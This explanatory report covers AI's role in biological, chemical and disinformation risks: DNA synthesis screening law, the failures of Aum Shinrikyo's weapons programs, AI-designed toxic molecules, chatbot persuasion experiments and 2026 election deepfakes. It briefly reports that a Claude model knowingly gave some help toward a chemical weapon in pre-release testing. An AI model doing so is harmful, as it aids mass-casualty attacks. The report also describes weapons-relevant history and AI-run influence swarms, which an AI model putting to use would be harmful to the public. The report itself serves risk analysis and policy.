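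Better screening would have to judge an unfamiliar sequence by what it does instead of what it looks like. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said that predicting dangerous proteins that don't yet exist is a significant future challenge. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes another approach, Google DeepMind's SynthID Bio, which puts a hidden mark in AI-designed proteins without making them work less well, so that a supplier could tell where a design came from. It is a proof of concept, and an attacker could presumably use a design program that adds no mark.

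### The law at the end of 2026

For years, screening DNA orders was voluntary almost everywhere. *AI can already evade DNA synthesis screening*, an article written before the latest American policy, found that no country legally required suppliers to screen. The United States had come closest in 2024, with a framework that required suppliers to declare their own compliance if they wanted to sell to customers with federal research money. An executive order suspended the framework in May 2025.

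The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains its terms. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. These suppliers must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must not run any job that the software has not approved. A laboratory can lose its funding at once for a violation and be barred from federal money for up to five years.

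The policy takes effect in stages and reaches full force in October 2027, so as of December 2026 the United States has a binding rule that it does not yet fully enforce. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* identifies the change from self-declaration to outside verification as the main difference from 2024. That change depends on extensive work by NIST, whose duties are subject to available funding.

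The rule also works only through research grants, so private laboratories, companies and individuals who take no federal money may still buy from suppliers that do not screen. The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), a Senate bill, would direct the Secretary of Commerce to write rules for DNA synthesis. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced it in January. NTI wants Congress to merge it with a similar House bill and pass the result early in the next session.

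Other governments are taking similar steps. The UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* sets out good practice. Internet Info Agency's *UK Plans Legislation to Regulate AI-Driven Gene Synthesis Amid Biosecurity Concerns* (2026) reported in August that ministers were considering a law requiring customer checks and reports of suspicious activity. Hopkins (2026) describes parallel efforts in the European Union and New Zealand in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*. She expects American rules to spread without a treaty because foreign suppliers will want to sell to American customers. That seems plausible for large exporters, but suppliers with only local customers have no such incentive.

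Specialists welcomed the American policy with reservations. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese-language account of *Science*'s reporting, quotes Drew Endy of Stanford University calling the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that synthetic DNA is only one route to a dangerous pathogen. She also wants more spending on vaccines and hospital readiness, which would help in both natural and deliberate epidemics.

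### Defenses against an unknown pathogen

A good mask works against an airborne virus that nobody has identified, whereas a vaccine needs a particular target and screening software needs some idea of what to look for. An N95 respirator, the close-fitting mask common in American hospitals, filters out at least 95% of test particles. More particles usually get in through leaks around the edges than through the filter, and American workplace regulators assume that a well-fitted N95 reduces the particles its wearer breathes in to a tenth.

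People have to own a respirator before they need it, and they have to wear it. AI has almost no effect on how many respirators are available or whether people wear them. In March 2020 American officials estimated that a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion N95s in a year, about a hundred times the national stockpile. Factories could not catch up for months. Reusable rubber respirators would ease the shortage, since one can last a health worker through a whole outbreak, but they are uncomfortable and make speech harder to understand.

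Cleaner indoor air asks less of people. Epidemiologists have estimated its effect since the 1970s with the Wells–Riley equation, which in simplified form gives a person's chance of infection as

1 − e^(−*d*/*v*),

where *d* is the average number of infectious doses the person would breathe in at the room's usual ventilation and *v* is how many times more clean air the room now gets. If *d* is 1, the chance is 63%. Doubling the clean air cuts it to 39%, and a fourfold increase cuts it to 22%. If the person also wears a respirator that removes nine-tenths of the particles, doubling the clean air brings the chance down to about 5%. The equation assumes that air mixes evenly, so it understates the danger to someone sitting beside the infected person, and it says nothing about diseases that spread by touch.

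Building owners can already get cleaner air from stronger ventilation, portable filters, or lamps whose ultraviolet light kills airborne microbes. The difficulty is similar to that of patching software, because the owners of millions of separate buildings must each buy, install and maintain the equipment. Owners also pay for it, while most of the benefit goes to tenants, pupils or customers. Cleaner air does reduce colds and flu, so a school or office benefits even if no attack ever comes.

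Sewage monitoring can give earlier warning of an outbreak, though it protects nobody by itself. With many viruses, infected people shed viral genetic material into the sewers, often before they see a doctor. The usual tests look for particular known viruses. Metagenomic sequencing instead reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample, and software then searches for new sequences that are becoming more common. That search is mainly an information problem, and AI should help with it. Someone still has to collect samples in many cities and pay for the sequencing, and a virus that few people carry may leave too little genetic material to detect.

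If infections double every three days, finding an outbreak ten days sooner means finding it when about a tenth as many people have been infected. Vaccine developers could also start ten days earlier, whereas designing the vaccine instantly would have saved only two days in 2020.

Governments have begun to invest. The Cabinet Office's July progress report, *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), includes a new national approach to monitoring for disease. In October the British government announced a laboratory that will use AI to strengthen the country's resilience to biological threats, with up to £300 million from the state and companies (Cabinet Office, *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, 2026). But a warning also needs someone with the authority to act on it. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats COVID-19 as a stress test of the existing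 American monitoring systems and examines who should pay for and govern a better system. A health official who sees an unfamiliar sequence rising in one city's sewage, with no patients yet, would have to decide whether to close schools on that evidence. If the first few alarms prove harmless, officials will probably respond more slowly to the next one.

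## Chemical weapons, from Aum Shinrikyo to AI-designed toxic molecules

A nerve agent, a poison that disrupts the signals between nerves and muscles, can kill within minutes, whereas sewage monitoring can reveal a spreading virus days before patients appear. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made the nerve agent sarin and killed people with it in 1994 and 1995. It also tried for years to make biological weapons. The cult had money, trained scientists and little police interference, so its failures show what else can hold an attacker back.

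### What the cult tried to make

Shoko Asahara founded Aum as a yoga school in Tokyo in 1984. He predicted the end of the world and decided to hasten it after losing badly in the 1990 parliamentary election. By 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

The fullest account of the cult's weapons is *Aum Shinrikyo*, a study for the Center for a New American Security, a research institute. For the second edition, Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) drew on years of interviews and letters with members, some of them on death row. The scientist who ran the biological program refused to speak to them, so they had to infer part of its history. They also revised the first edition's conclusion that the cult's factory had produced a little sarin, concluding instead that it had produced none.

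| Date | Weapon and target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spring and summer 1990 | Liquid meant to contain botulinum toxin, around Tokyo | No known casualties |
| Summer 1993 | Anthrax bacteria, in Tokyo | No known casualties |
| November 1993 | Sarin, against the leader of a rival religious group | No effect |
| December 1993 | Sarin, against the same man | Truck caught fire, one attacker badly poisoned |
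| 27 June 1994 | Sarin, against judges in the city of Matsumoto | 8 dead, about 200 injured, judges survived |
| 20 March 1995 | Sarin, on the Tokyo subway | 13 dead by 2012, thousands injured |

At Asahara's trial, prosecutors first put the toll of the subway attack at 11 dead and 3,796 injured. The count later rose to 13 dead and 6,252 injured, and a 14th victim died in 2020. Most of the 6,252 are people who sought compensation, and Danzig and colleagues think only a few hundred suffered serious physical harm. Some survivors still had memory problems more than seven years later.

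### Why the biological program failed

Seiichi Endo, who led the biological work, had studied viruses, but both his weapons depended on bacteria. He collected botulinum bacteria from soil and may never have isolated a strain that makes much toxin. His anthrax was a vaccine strain, which does not normally cause the disease. Other members knew this but believed Endo had made it dangerous. Later tests on samples indicate that he had not.

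Production went wrong too. The cult brewed roughly 450 tonnes of botulinum liquid, but other bacteria contaminated the tanks. One member fell into a tank and nearly drowned, but did not become ill. The sprayers broke down repeatedly, and one "spouted like a whale", as a member recalls in Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011).

The cult could not tell why the anthrax had failed. Endo said the sprayer had killed it, while others suspected it had never worked. Bleek argues that if the cult had overcome any one obstacle, it would still have faced several more.

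### Why the chemical program got further

Masami Tsuchiya, who had a master's degree in chemistry, read about nerve agents in a university library. He made a little sarin within about a month of setting up his equipment. Danzig and colleagues' rule of thumb is that terrorists need days to make a conventional bomb, weeks for a chemical weapon, months for a biological one and years for a nuclear one. Aum's history suggests that "weeks" describes only the first small batch, because its sarin didn't kill anyone for another 11 months.

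Tsuchiya was a better scientist than Endo, but Danzig and colleagues also give reasons that would apply to other groups. A trained chemist can learn more of the job from books, and more people know how to run a chemical plant than how to grow bacteria at scale. Ordinary businesses bought the materials Aum needed, whereas an order for a dangerous strain would have attracted attention. A chemist can check the strength of a batch within an hour, while a biologist usually needs animal tests. Quick testing may be the most important advantage for a group that learns by trial and error, since it shows sooner which attempts have failed.

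Aum never made sarin on the scale it wanted. Its leaders asked for tens of tonnes and built a factory with up to 100 workers, which the United Nations later valued at $30 million. All the sarin the cult used came from laboratory batches. Tomomasa Nakagawa, the cult's doctor, blamed managers who copied a laboratory method at full scale without knowing how to run such a project. He believed the cult would have succeeded within a few more years.

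The cult also had trouble handling and spreading the sarin. The attacker who was poisoned in December 1993 survived because he received antidotes. In Matsumoto the wind carried the gas away from the judges and into other people's homes. Bad smells and an accident at the factory site alarmed the neighbors, but the cult continued despite all these problems.

The police reduced the harm, partly by accident. In late 1994 they found traces of sarin production in soil near the factory, but Japan had no law against making poison gas. When the news came out on 1 January 1995, the cult destroyed its stock for fear of a raid. In March it learned that a raid was coming and hurriedly made a new batch, about half as strong as the sarin it had used in Matsumoto. Danzig and colleagues conclude that the subway attack would have killed more people if the cult had kept its earlier stock or spread the new batch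 better.

A good AI model could have corrected some of Aum's mistakes, such as treating a factory as a large laboratory. The cult also trusted only a small circle with its weapons, so it often gave jobs to loyal members who lacked the right training. AI could have eased this problem too, because a group that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can get expert advice without having to trust an outsider.

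But Aum also ignored good advice. A member who helped build the first sarin truck warned that it would catch fire, and his superior told him to build it anyway. Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016) blame fantastical thinking, ideology and capricious leadership for the failures of the cult's chemical and nuclear projects. A better adviser would not necessarily have changed any of these.

According to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019), prominent Americans predicted after Aum's attacks that terrorists would cause mass casualties with an unconventional weapon within five or ten years. No terrorist chemical attack since then has injured as many people as the one in Tokyo. This is some evidence that the obstacles are real, but almost all of it predates capable AI models.

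### Forty thousand molecules in six hours

Aum used poisons that chemists had known about for decades. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) showed that AI could propose new ones. It describes an experiment that a small American drug company prepared for a conference on weapons risks. The company's model normally designs possible medicines and avoids molecules that it predicts will be toxic. The researchers made it favor those molecules instead, and in under six hours it proposed about 40,000 that passed their threshold for predicted toxicity.

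The list included VX, one of the deadliest known nerve agents, although the training data contained no nerve agents. This suggests at least some of the predictions were sound. The researchers did not make any of the molecules, so nobody knows how many would be as poisonous as the model predicted.

A long list of candidates also leaves an attacker with a lot of work. Suppose one molecule in ten is as toxic as predicted, and one in eight of those is practical to make, store and spread. Only one in 80 would then be usable, and a chemist who could make and test one a week would need about a year and a half, on average, to find the first. An attacker who chose a known agent could skip that search. In *A different shade of grey*, a reply to the experiment, von Csefalvay (2022) objects that the world already has enough chemical warfare agents. Aum's history supports him, since the cult had several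 to choose from and struggled to make and spread them.

A new agent could still be useful to someone who wanted to avoid controls or detection, most likely a state with good laboratories. Soviet chemists developed the Novichok nerve agents without modern AI, and governments added them to the international control lists only in 2019, the year after an attack with one in Salisbury, England. AI could make it easier to search for new agents, but the state would still have to do the laboratory work.

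### What tests of newer models have found

Public tests of AI and chemical weapons mostly measure knowledge. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports scores on multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for knowledge of chemical weapons. All the leading models scored significantly above the human experts' 43.3%. In a separate test, some models answered almost every dangerous question. DeepSeek-V3 refused 3.3% of them, and one Qwen model refused 1.3%.

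The study concludes that this knowledge lowers the barriers for attackers. It probably does for people who would not know where to look, but Tsuchiya found what he needed in a library in 1993. Once every model beats the experts, the test is also of little use for telling which one would help an attacker most. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025), a review of the field, still described tacit knowledge as a key barrier that kept such models from a higher risk rating.

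By 2026 Anthropic was treating several of its models as able to give people with basic technical backgrounds significant help with known chemical or biological weapons. It now focuses on whether a model could replace expert researchers or greatly speed up their work, according to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*. The newest automated test that MCNAIR found for this higher level of capability covers RNA design, so it provides little evidence about chemistry. Anthropic judges that Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, gives unskilled attackers limited help, though it is uncertain about this.

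Safeguards sometimes fail. In tests before its release, Claude Opus 4.6 knowingly gave some support to efforts to develop a chemical weapon, according to SOFX's *Anthropic Safety Report Finds AI Model Assisted Chemical Weapon Development in Testing* (2026). Anthropic nevertheless rated the overall catastrophic risk as very low. Such judgments are hard for outsiders to check. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) found that developers' reports were weak on examples of test material and exact test conditions. Developers have good reason to keep some of the questions secret, but less reason to withhold how they ran the tests.

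### The treaty and the control of ingredients

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the development, production, storage and use of chemical weapons. Nearly every country belongs to it. Members must also make these acts crimes under domestic law, which closes the kind of gap that hampered the Japanese police. Japan passed a law against sarin a month after the subway attack.

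The Convention lists dangerous chemicals in three schedules, along with many of their precursors, the ingredients used to make them. Some precursors also go into pesticides, plastics or medicines, so governments cannot simply ban them. Companies declare their production and use above certain amounts, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit plants to check. Exporters need licences for many sales. Like the screening of DNA orders, these controls can stop even an attacker who has perfect instructions.

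The inspections work better for large plants than for a small group's laboratory, and they have not always stopped states from using chemical weapons. Syria joined the Convention in 2013 and gave up its declared stockpile, but OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had used such weapons again.

The Convention bans making any toxic chemical as a weapon, listed or not, but its special checks apply only to listed chemicals. In OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a working group of 15 experts recommends using AI to look for gaps in the lists, including ways to make known agents from uncontrolled ingredients. Defenders who repeated the Urbina experiment for this purpose would therefore get a list of chemicals to watch. Governments would still have to agree to control these chemicals, and industry might need some of them.

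The working group says that illegal production has historically required practical skill, precursors, special equipment and supply chains. It finds that AI tools can already reduce the time and expertise needed for planning. It is also concerned about "cloud laboratories", companies whose robots run experiments for remote customers. A customer might never buy equipment or touch a chemical, so authorities who watch only purchases could miss part of the work. A RAND study that the group cites identified 15 such laboratories. Because there are so few, checks on customers and their requests could work much as they do at DNA suppliers, but one company's refusal to take part would weaken them in the same way.

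The group also wants the OPCW to use AI for its own paperwork. A model could translate countries' declarations, make them searchable and flag inconsistencies for an expert to review. This would help inspectors choose where to look, but they would still have to visit the plant and take samples.

### What limits the defense after a release

The rescuers in Tokyo initially lacked information, as the police took about three hours to identify sarin. A doctor who had treated victims in Matsumoto recognised the symptoms on the television news and sent advice to hospitals in Tokyo. An AI model could now suggest the same diagnosis in seconds.

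Treatment depends more on supplies and people. Antidotes to sarin have existed for decades, but someone has to give them quickly, and a hospital can use only what it has in stock. Victims' clothes can give off vapor, so crews need protective suits and somewhere to undress and wash large numbers of people. Most of the Tokyo victims made their own way to hospital without being washed, and about one in ten ambulance workers developed symptoms.

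Detectors could give earlier warning of a chemical attack, and the OPCW's working group thinks AI could make them faster and more sensitive, partly by combining readings from several sensors. A subway operator would still have to buy the detectors, maintain them and respond to false alarms. If each of 1,000 detectors gave one false alarm a year, staff would have to respond to nearly three a day. Better software could reduce that number, so AI may help more with detection than with most other parts of chemical defense.

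The group also recommends AI-supported virtual reality for training OPCW inspectors. Ambulance crews could use similar exercises to practise more often than they can in expensive live drills. But they would still need practice in real protective suits, which are hot and make simple tasks difficult.

### Harm that needs quantity and harm that spreads

A chemical agent harms only the people it reaches, so an attacker who wants to hurt twice as many people must usually make and spread about twice as much. A contagious disease multiplies as it passes from person to person. If each patient infects two others, one case leads to 1,024 new cases in the tenth round of infection, and starting with two cases would produce that number only one round sooner.

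Because of this difference, AI would help small chemical attacks much more than large ones. In an invented example, an attack costs $50,000 to plan, plus $10,000 for each unit of poison made and spread. An attack with one unit costs $60,000, and if AI made planning free, it would cost $10,000. An attack with 100 units costs $1,050,000, and free planning would save less than 5%. The real gap is probably smaller, because large-scale production needs extra knowledge, as Aum's factory showed.

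With a contagious disease, the attacker's physical work does not have to grow with the number of victims, so getting the right information could remain a large part of the difficulty even in an attack that harmed millions. This does not apply to weapons such as anthrax and botulinum toxin, because the illnesses they cause hardly ever spread from person to person. That is why Aum tried to brew its biological weapons by the tonne.

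Defenders also have less time to respond to a chemical release than to an epidemic. Most injuries from a chemical release happen within minutes or hours, so rescuers depend on the antidotes, suits and training they already have. An epidemic may leave months to develop a vaccine, but it can keep growing during that time.

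## Disinformation, persuasion experiments and elections

Disinformation is false or misleading information that someone spreads deliberately. It can spread from person to person, but only if people notice it and choose to pass it on. To influence an election with it, a campaign has to make the content, reach voters, get them to believe it, and change whether or how they vote. AI clearly makes the content cheaper to produce, so the added danger depends on whether AI also helps with the other steps.

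### The cost of content before AI

False content was cheap to make even before AI. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, point out that Photoshop has long let people make convincing fake pictures. Fact-checkers at the time were struggling less with AI than with crude edits and real pictures taken out of context. Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, studied realistic AI-made fakes from that year's elections. About half were not meant to deceive anyone, and the makers of the rest could have produced something similar cheaply without AI. Kapoor and Narayanan consider distribution the main bottleneck.

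Russia's past campaigns fit this view because each relied on an audience that someone else had built. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, Russian operatives placed articles by an invented writer on real news sites in 2016. In 2020 they recruited freelance journalists who did not know whom they were working for, and in 2024 they secretly paid American influencers.

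### What makes a chatbot persuasive

AI might still help with the next step, getting people to believe a message. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest study of this question, in which 76,977 British adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 (disagree) to 100 (agree), discussed it by text with a model that argued for one side, and rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved people about nine points more than a control group that had no such conversation. Talking to a model moved people 41% to 52% more than reading a 200-word message the same model had written.

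The researchers also varied the models and their instructions to see what made them more persuasive.

| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of the same size | 3.5 |
| For open models, a second model that picks the most persuasive of at least 12 replies | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
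| Information about the participant | 0.4 |

Tailoring arguments to each person, which many people had feared would make AI persuasive, added less than anything else in the table. The models did best when they packed a conversation with factual claims. Model size also mattered less than many people expected. The reply-picking method raised a model small enough to run on a laptop from about six points to nine, matching a version of GPT-4o from 2024. A campaign can therefore run a persuasive chatbot without a leading AI company's permission.

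Making the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Of the 466,769 claims the researchers checked, 81% were mostly accurate. But only 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate when it was told to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. The falsehoods were probably a side effect of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to invent facts, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive.

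### AI against champion debaters

The same research group then compared AI with skilled people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and professional canvassers who raise money for charities. They offered prizes of up to £1,000 and let the debaters choose the issues and research them in advance.

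| Persuader | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 13 to 14 |

The AI's advantage came from speed. It wrote replies of almost 300 words in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and pace, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. Participants were also bad at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether participants felt the persuader had made things up.

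AI changed behavior as well as opinions, at least for small sums. In another experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for a conversation with a canvasser.

These effects mostly faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. A campaign would have to talk to voters shortly before they vote, or repeatedly, and nobody has yet shown whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

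### From paid participants to voters

The participants in these experiments had agreed to take part and were paid, whereas a voter who gets a political message on a phone can delete it after three words. A ten-point move on a scale of agreement also doesn't mean that one voter in ten changed sides. People hold firmer views about famous candidates than about most policies. When Lin and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots before the 2024 presidential election, a model that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters only about four points toward her.

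An invented example shows how a campaign can gain much more from getting voters to listen to its chatbot than from making the chatbot more persuasive. Suppose the chatbot writes to a million voters, 2% of them finish a conversation, and each of those moves ten points. The average shift across the million is 0.2 points, or about 0.03 if only a seventh of the effect survives until the election. A chatbot twice as persuasive would raise that to about 0.06. If every voter finished a conversation with the original chatbot, the figure would be about 1.4.

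Experiments during real campaigns support this caution. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) cites an analysis of 40 field experiments in which contact from American campaigns had, on average, no effect on which candidate people chose in general elections. In another experiment, 1.7 million voters saw an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with minimal effect. These experiments show that sending people more messages rarely changes many votes, but most of them tested ads, letters, calls or visits, so they do not rule out a larger effect from a long conversation with AI.

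Hundreds of millions of people use general chatbots every week, and some already choose to talk to them about politics. These conversations can shift political views even when nobody has designed them to. The company that runs the chatbot already has the user's attention, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that such companies could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for. An outside campaign would have to get its claims into the chatbot's answers.

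### Limited demand and the threat of swarms

Simon, Altay and Mercier argued in 2023 that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown because demand limits its spread more than supply does. False stories were already free and plentiful, yet the average internet user saw few of them. A small, very active group, often strong partisans with little trust in institutions, consumed most of them. Producing more false stories would not give people more time to read them. They also cite an estimate that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times more than that of reliable news to tip the balance toward misinformation.

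They limited this argument to rich democracies with strong news media. The argument is also weaker for harms that depend on convincing only a few people, such as threatening an election worker or using faked voices and video to steal money. In 2023 they set aside as speculative the idea that chatbots might build relationships with people and then mislead them. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert operations now use AI to hold conversations with the public.

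The strongest reply concerns "swarms", groups of AI accounts that work together. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn that swarms could imitate the way people behave in groups. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) defines a swarm as several AI agents that keep partly stable identities, share information, adapt to reactions and pursue a common goal with some independence. Many accounts that one person runs using AI do not meet this definition.

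A swarm of AI-run accounts could help a disinformation campaign reach people and be believed. If 50 accounts in a local parents' group post about school lunches for months, then all complain about the same candidate, a reader may conclude that most parents agree. The accounts can also test different messages and repeat the ones that get a response. AI removes a real limit on such campaigns, because running these accounts used to take many hours of human work.

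A swarm of a thousand fake accounts reaches few real people if the accounts mostly talk to one another. The accounts need to join groups that real people read and get past platforms' checks for fake accounts. These checks are an institutional limit that platforms can tighten, for example by asking for proof of identity, though this also burdens people who have good reasons to stay anonymous. The evidence that swarms can work in principle is much stronger than the evidence that one has changed public opinion.

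### What investigators found in 2024 and 2025

About half the world's population could vote in the elections of 2023 and 2024. Up to 20,000 voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice discouraged them from voting. Calvet-Bademunt, who writes for the think tank The Future of Free Speech, reports that the Alan Turing Institute found no significant evidence that AI had altered results in the elections it studied, including those in Britain and France. The collapse some commentators had predicted did not happen, though investigators could easily miss a shift of a few thousand votes.

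American politicians were using deepfakes openly in 2025. Route Fifty's *AI's elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025) describes an ad that Andrew Cuomo briefly posted against Zohran Mamdani, who later won the New York mayoral race. In Utah, the lieutenant governor warned voters about an AI-generated picture of false election results that appeared before the polls had closed.

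### The American midterm elections of 2026

Campaigns used far more AI in the November 2026 midterm elections. In March, for example, Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) described an ad by the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee. The ad shows a deepfake of the Texas Democrat James Talarico speaking to the camera.

The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 AI-generated ads by October, worth more than $137 million. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) gives the figure for the 2024 elections as $50,000. The $137 million averages about $620,000 per ad, most of which probably paid for showing the ads. If production is 5% of an ad's cost, free production would lower the total cost by only that 5%.

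Foreign operations found cheaper ways to reach people. OpenAI reported in October that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write almost 100 false news stories for small and medium-sized outlets. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes the researcher Darren Linvill, who found that the articles were convincing enough that legitimate outlets published them. Russia had needed to recruit real freelancers for similar work in 2020. AI also helped the operation reach readers, because an editor with few staff may accept a well-written article from a stranger.

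A video that appeared on 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, falsely accused Talarico of misconduct. More than 850,000 people saw it within a day, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, before the social media platform X suspended the account that posted it. Copies were still online a week later. Researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, a Russian network that had made a similar accusation against the Democrat Tim Walz in 2024.

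Even if all the viewers had been Texas voters, they would have made up less than 5% of the state's roughly 18 million registered voters. Talarico won, becoming the first Democrat to win a Senate election in Texas since 1988 (Cobler, 2026, *Talarico flips Texas Senate seat in historic Democratic breakthrough*). The video may still have reduced his margin of victory.

A second video, which researchers think came from the same network, attacked Sherrod Brown, a Senate candidate in Ohio. MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026) quotes Hany Farid, an expert on deepfakes, calling the video a "fairly low-tech fake". An experienced group evidently still thought crude fakes were worth making.

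The morning after the Talarico video appeared, Google's and Microsoft's AI tools were repeating its accusation to people who asked about it. The Council on Foreign Relations blames a "data void", a period when false claims are online but no reliable source has yet answered them. It is unclear whether the Russian group intended this. In tests between February and August, the Brennan Center, an American policy institute, found that chatbots consistently rejected familiar election myths, such as rigged voting machines. Journalists and officials had published rebuttals of those myths years before, but nobody had yet published one for the new video.

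Readers may trust a chatbot's answer more than a stranger's post, although only 1% of respondents in a survey cited by Xinhua considered AI their most credible source on elections. About two in five had already received election information from an AI search summary. AI companies could reduce the danger by having chatbots warn users when a claim is new and thinly sourced. Officials could publish corrections sooner, but DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* that cooperation between the federal government, the states and industry had weakened before the vote.

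### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The same persuasive ability can correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then answered that evidence in a conversation of about eight minutes. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

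Later experiments replicated the effect. Boissin and colleagues (2025) found that it was about as large whether participants thought they were talking to an AI or a human expert, so distrust of AI did not seem to be a serious obstacle. Labor is not a serious obstacle either, because a model can hold thousands of such conversations at once. The main limit is reach, because outside a paid study, someone who is sure that the Moon landings were fake has little reason to spend eight minutes talking to a program that disagrees.

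Attackers can use the method too. Costello and colleagues reported in 2026 that GPT-4o was about as good at strengthening belief in a conspiracy theory as at weakening it. Instructing the model to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to spread the false belief. That helps if the company running the model wants it to be accurate, but anyone running an open-weight model can leave the instruction out.

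### Fact-checks and Community Notes

AI can also write corrections for everyone who sees a post. On X, volunteers propose short corrections called Community Notes, and a note appears only if people who usually disagree with one another rate it as helpful. In 2025, X began letting AI programs propose notes, but people still rate them. Slaughter and colleagues (2025) found that once a note appears on a post, it cuts further reposts by almost half.

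The notes often appear late. Suppose that a post gets half of its remaining views every three hours, and that a note takes three hours to write and 12 to win approval. By the time the note appears, the post has had 97% of its views. If AI wrote the note instantly, the post would still have had 94% of them. Faster approval would help far more, but approval is slow because the platform requires opponents to agree, an institutional limit that also makes the notes trustworthy.

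Fact-checks without such approval are faster but may not improve people's judgment. DeVerna and colleagues (2024) showed people ChatGPT's verdicts on political headlines. The model identified 90% of the false headlines, yet on average participants became no better at telling true from false. When it mislabeled a true headline as false, they believed the headline less. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but readers still have to know when to trust them.

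### Labels that record where a picture came from

A label can show where a picture or video came from. Content Credentials, a standard that Adobe, Microsoft and others support, lets a camera or editing program attach a signed record of who made a file and how it has changed. Software creates the record automatically, so the method needs little labor, but the record can't show whether a caption is true.

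The label also has to reach the viewer. Anyone can remove the record by taking a screenshot, and many platforms discard it when a user uploads a file. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with such a record to eight platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that the video was artificial. Software that looks for signs of AI in the picture itself could identify some of the content that has lost its record, but most of the chatbots in the Brennan Center's tests could not recognise AI-generated images, even ones they had made themselves.

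Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which visibly labeling a written message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive. An argument can be just as good if a machine wrote it. A label should matter more for a fake video of a crime, because the video is evidence only if the crime happened.

### The liar's dividend

As people learn that AI can make convincing fakes, a guilty person can more easily dismiss real evidence as fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this the "liar's dividend". In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that a photograph of a large crowd at a Kamala Harris rally was an AI fake. The Atlantic Council (2024) notes that thousands of people had seen the crowd and that journalists had taken their own photographs. A private conversation usually has no outside witnesses who could confirm that a recording of it is real.

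The tactic is older than today's AI. Simon, Altay and Mercier point out that Trump had also questioned a genuine recording of himself that became public in 2016. They think partisanship and existing trust in the speaker matter more than whether the technology could have made a fake. In experiments with more than 15,000 Americans, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno found that politicians could win back some support by calling a true scandal misinformation. This worked when people had read about the scandal, but there was little sign that it worked when they had seen a video. The experiments predate the spread of convincing fake videos, so real videos may be easier to dismiss now.

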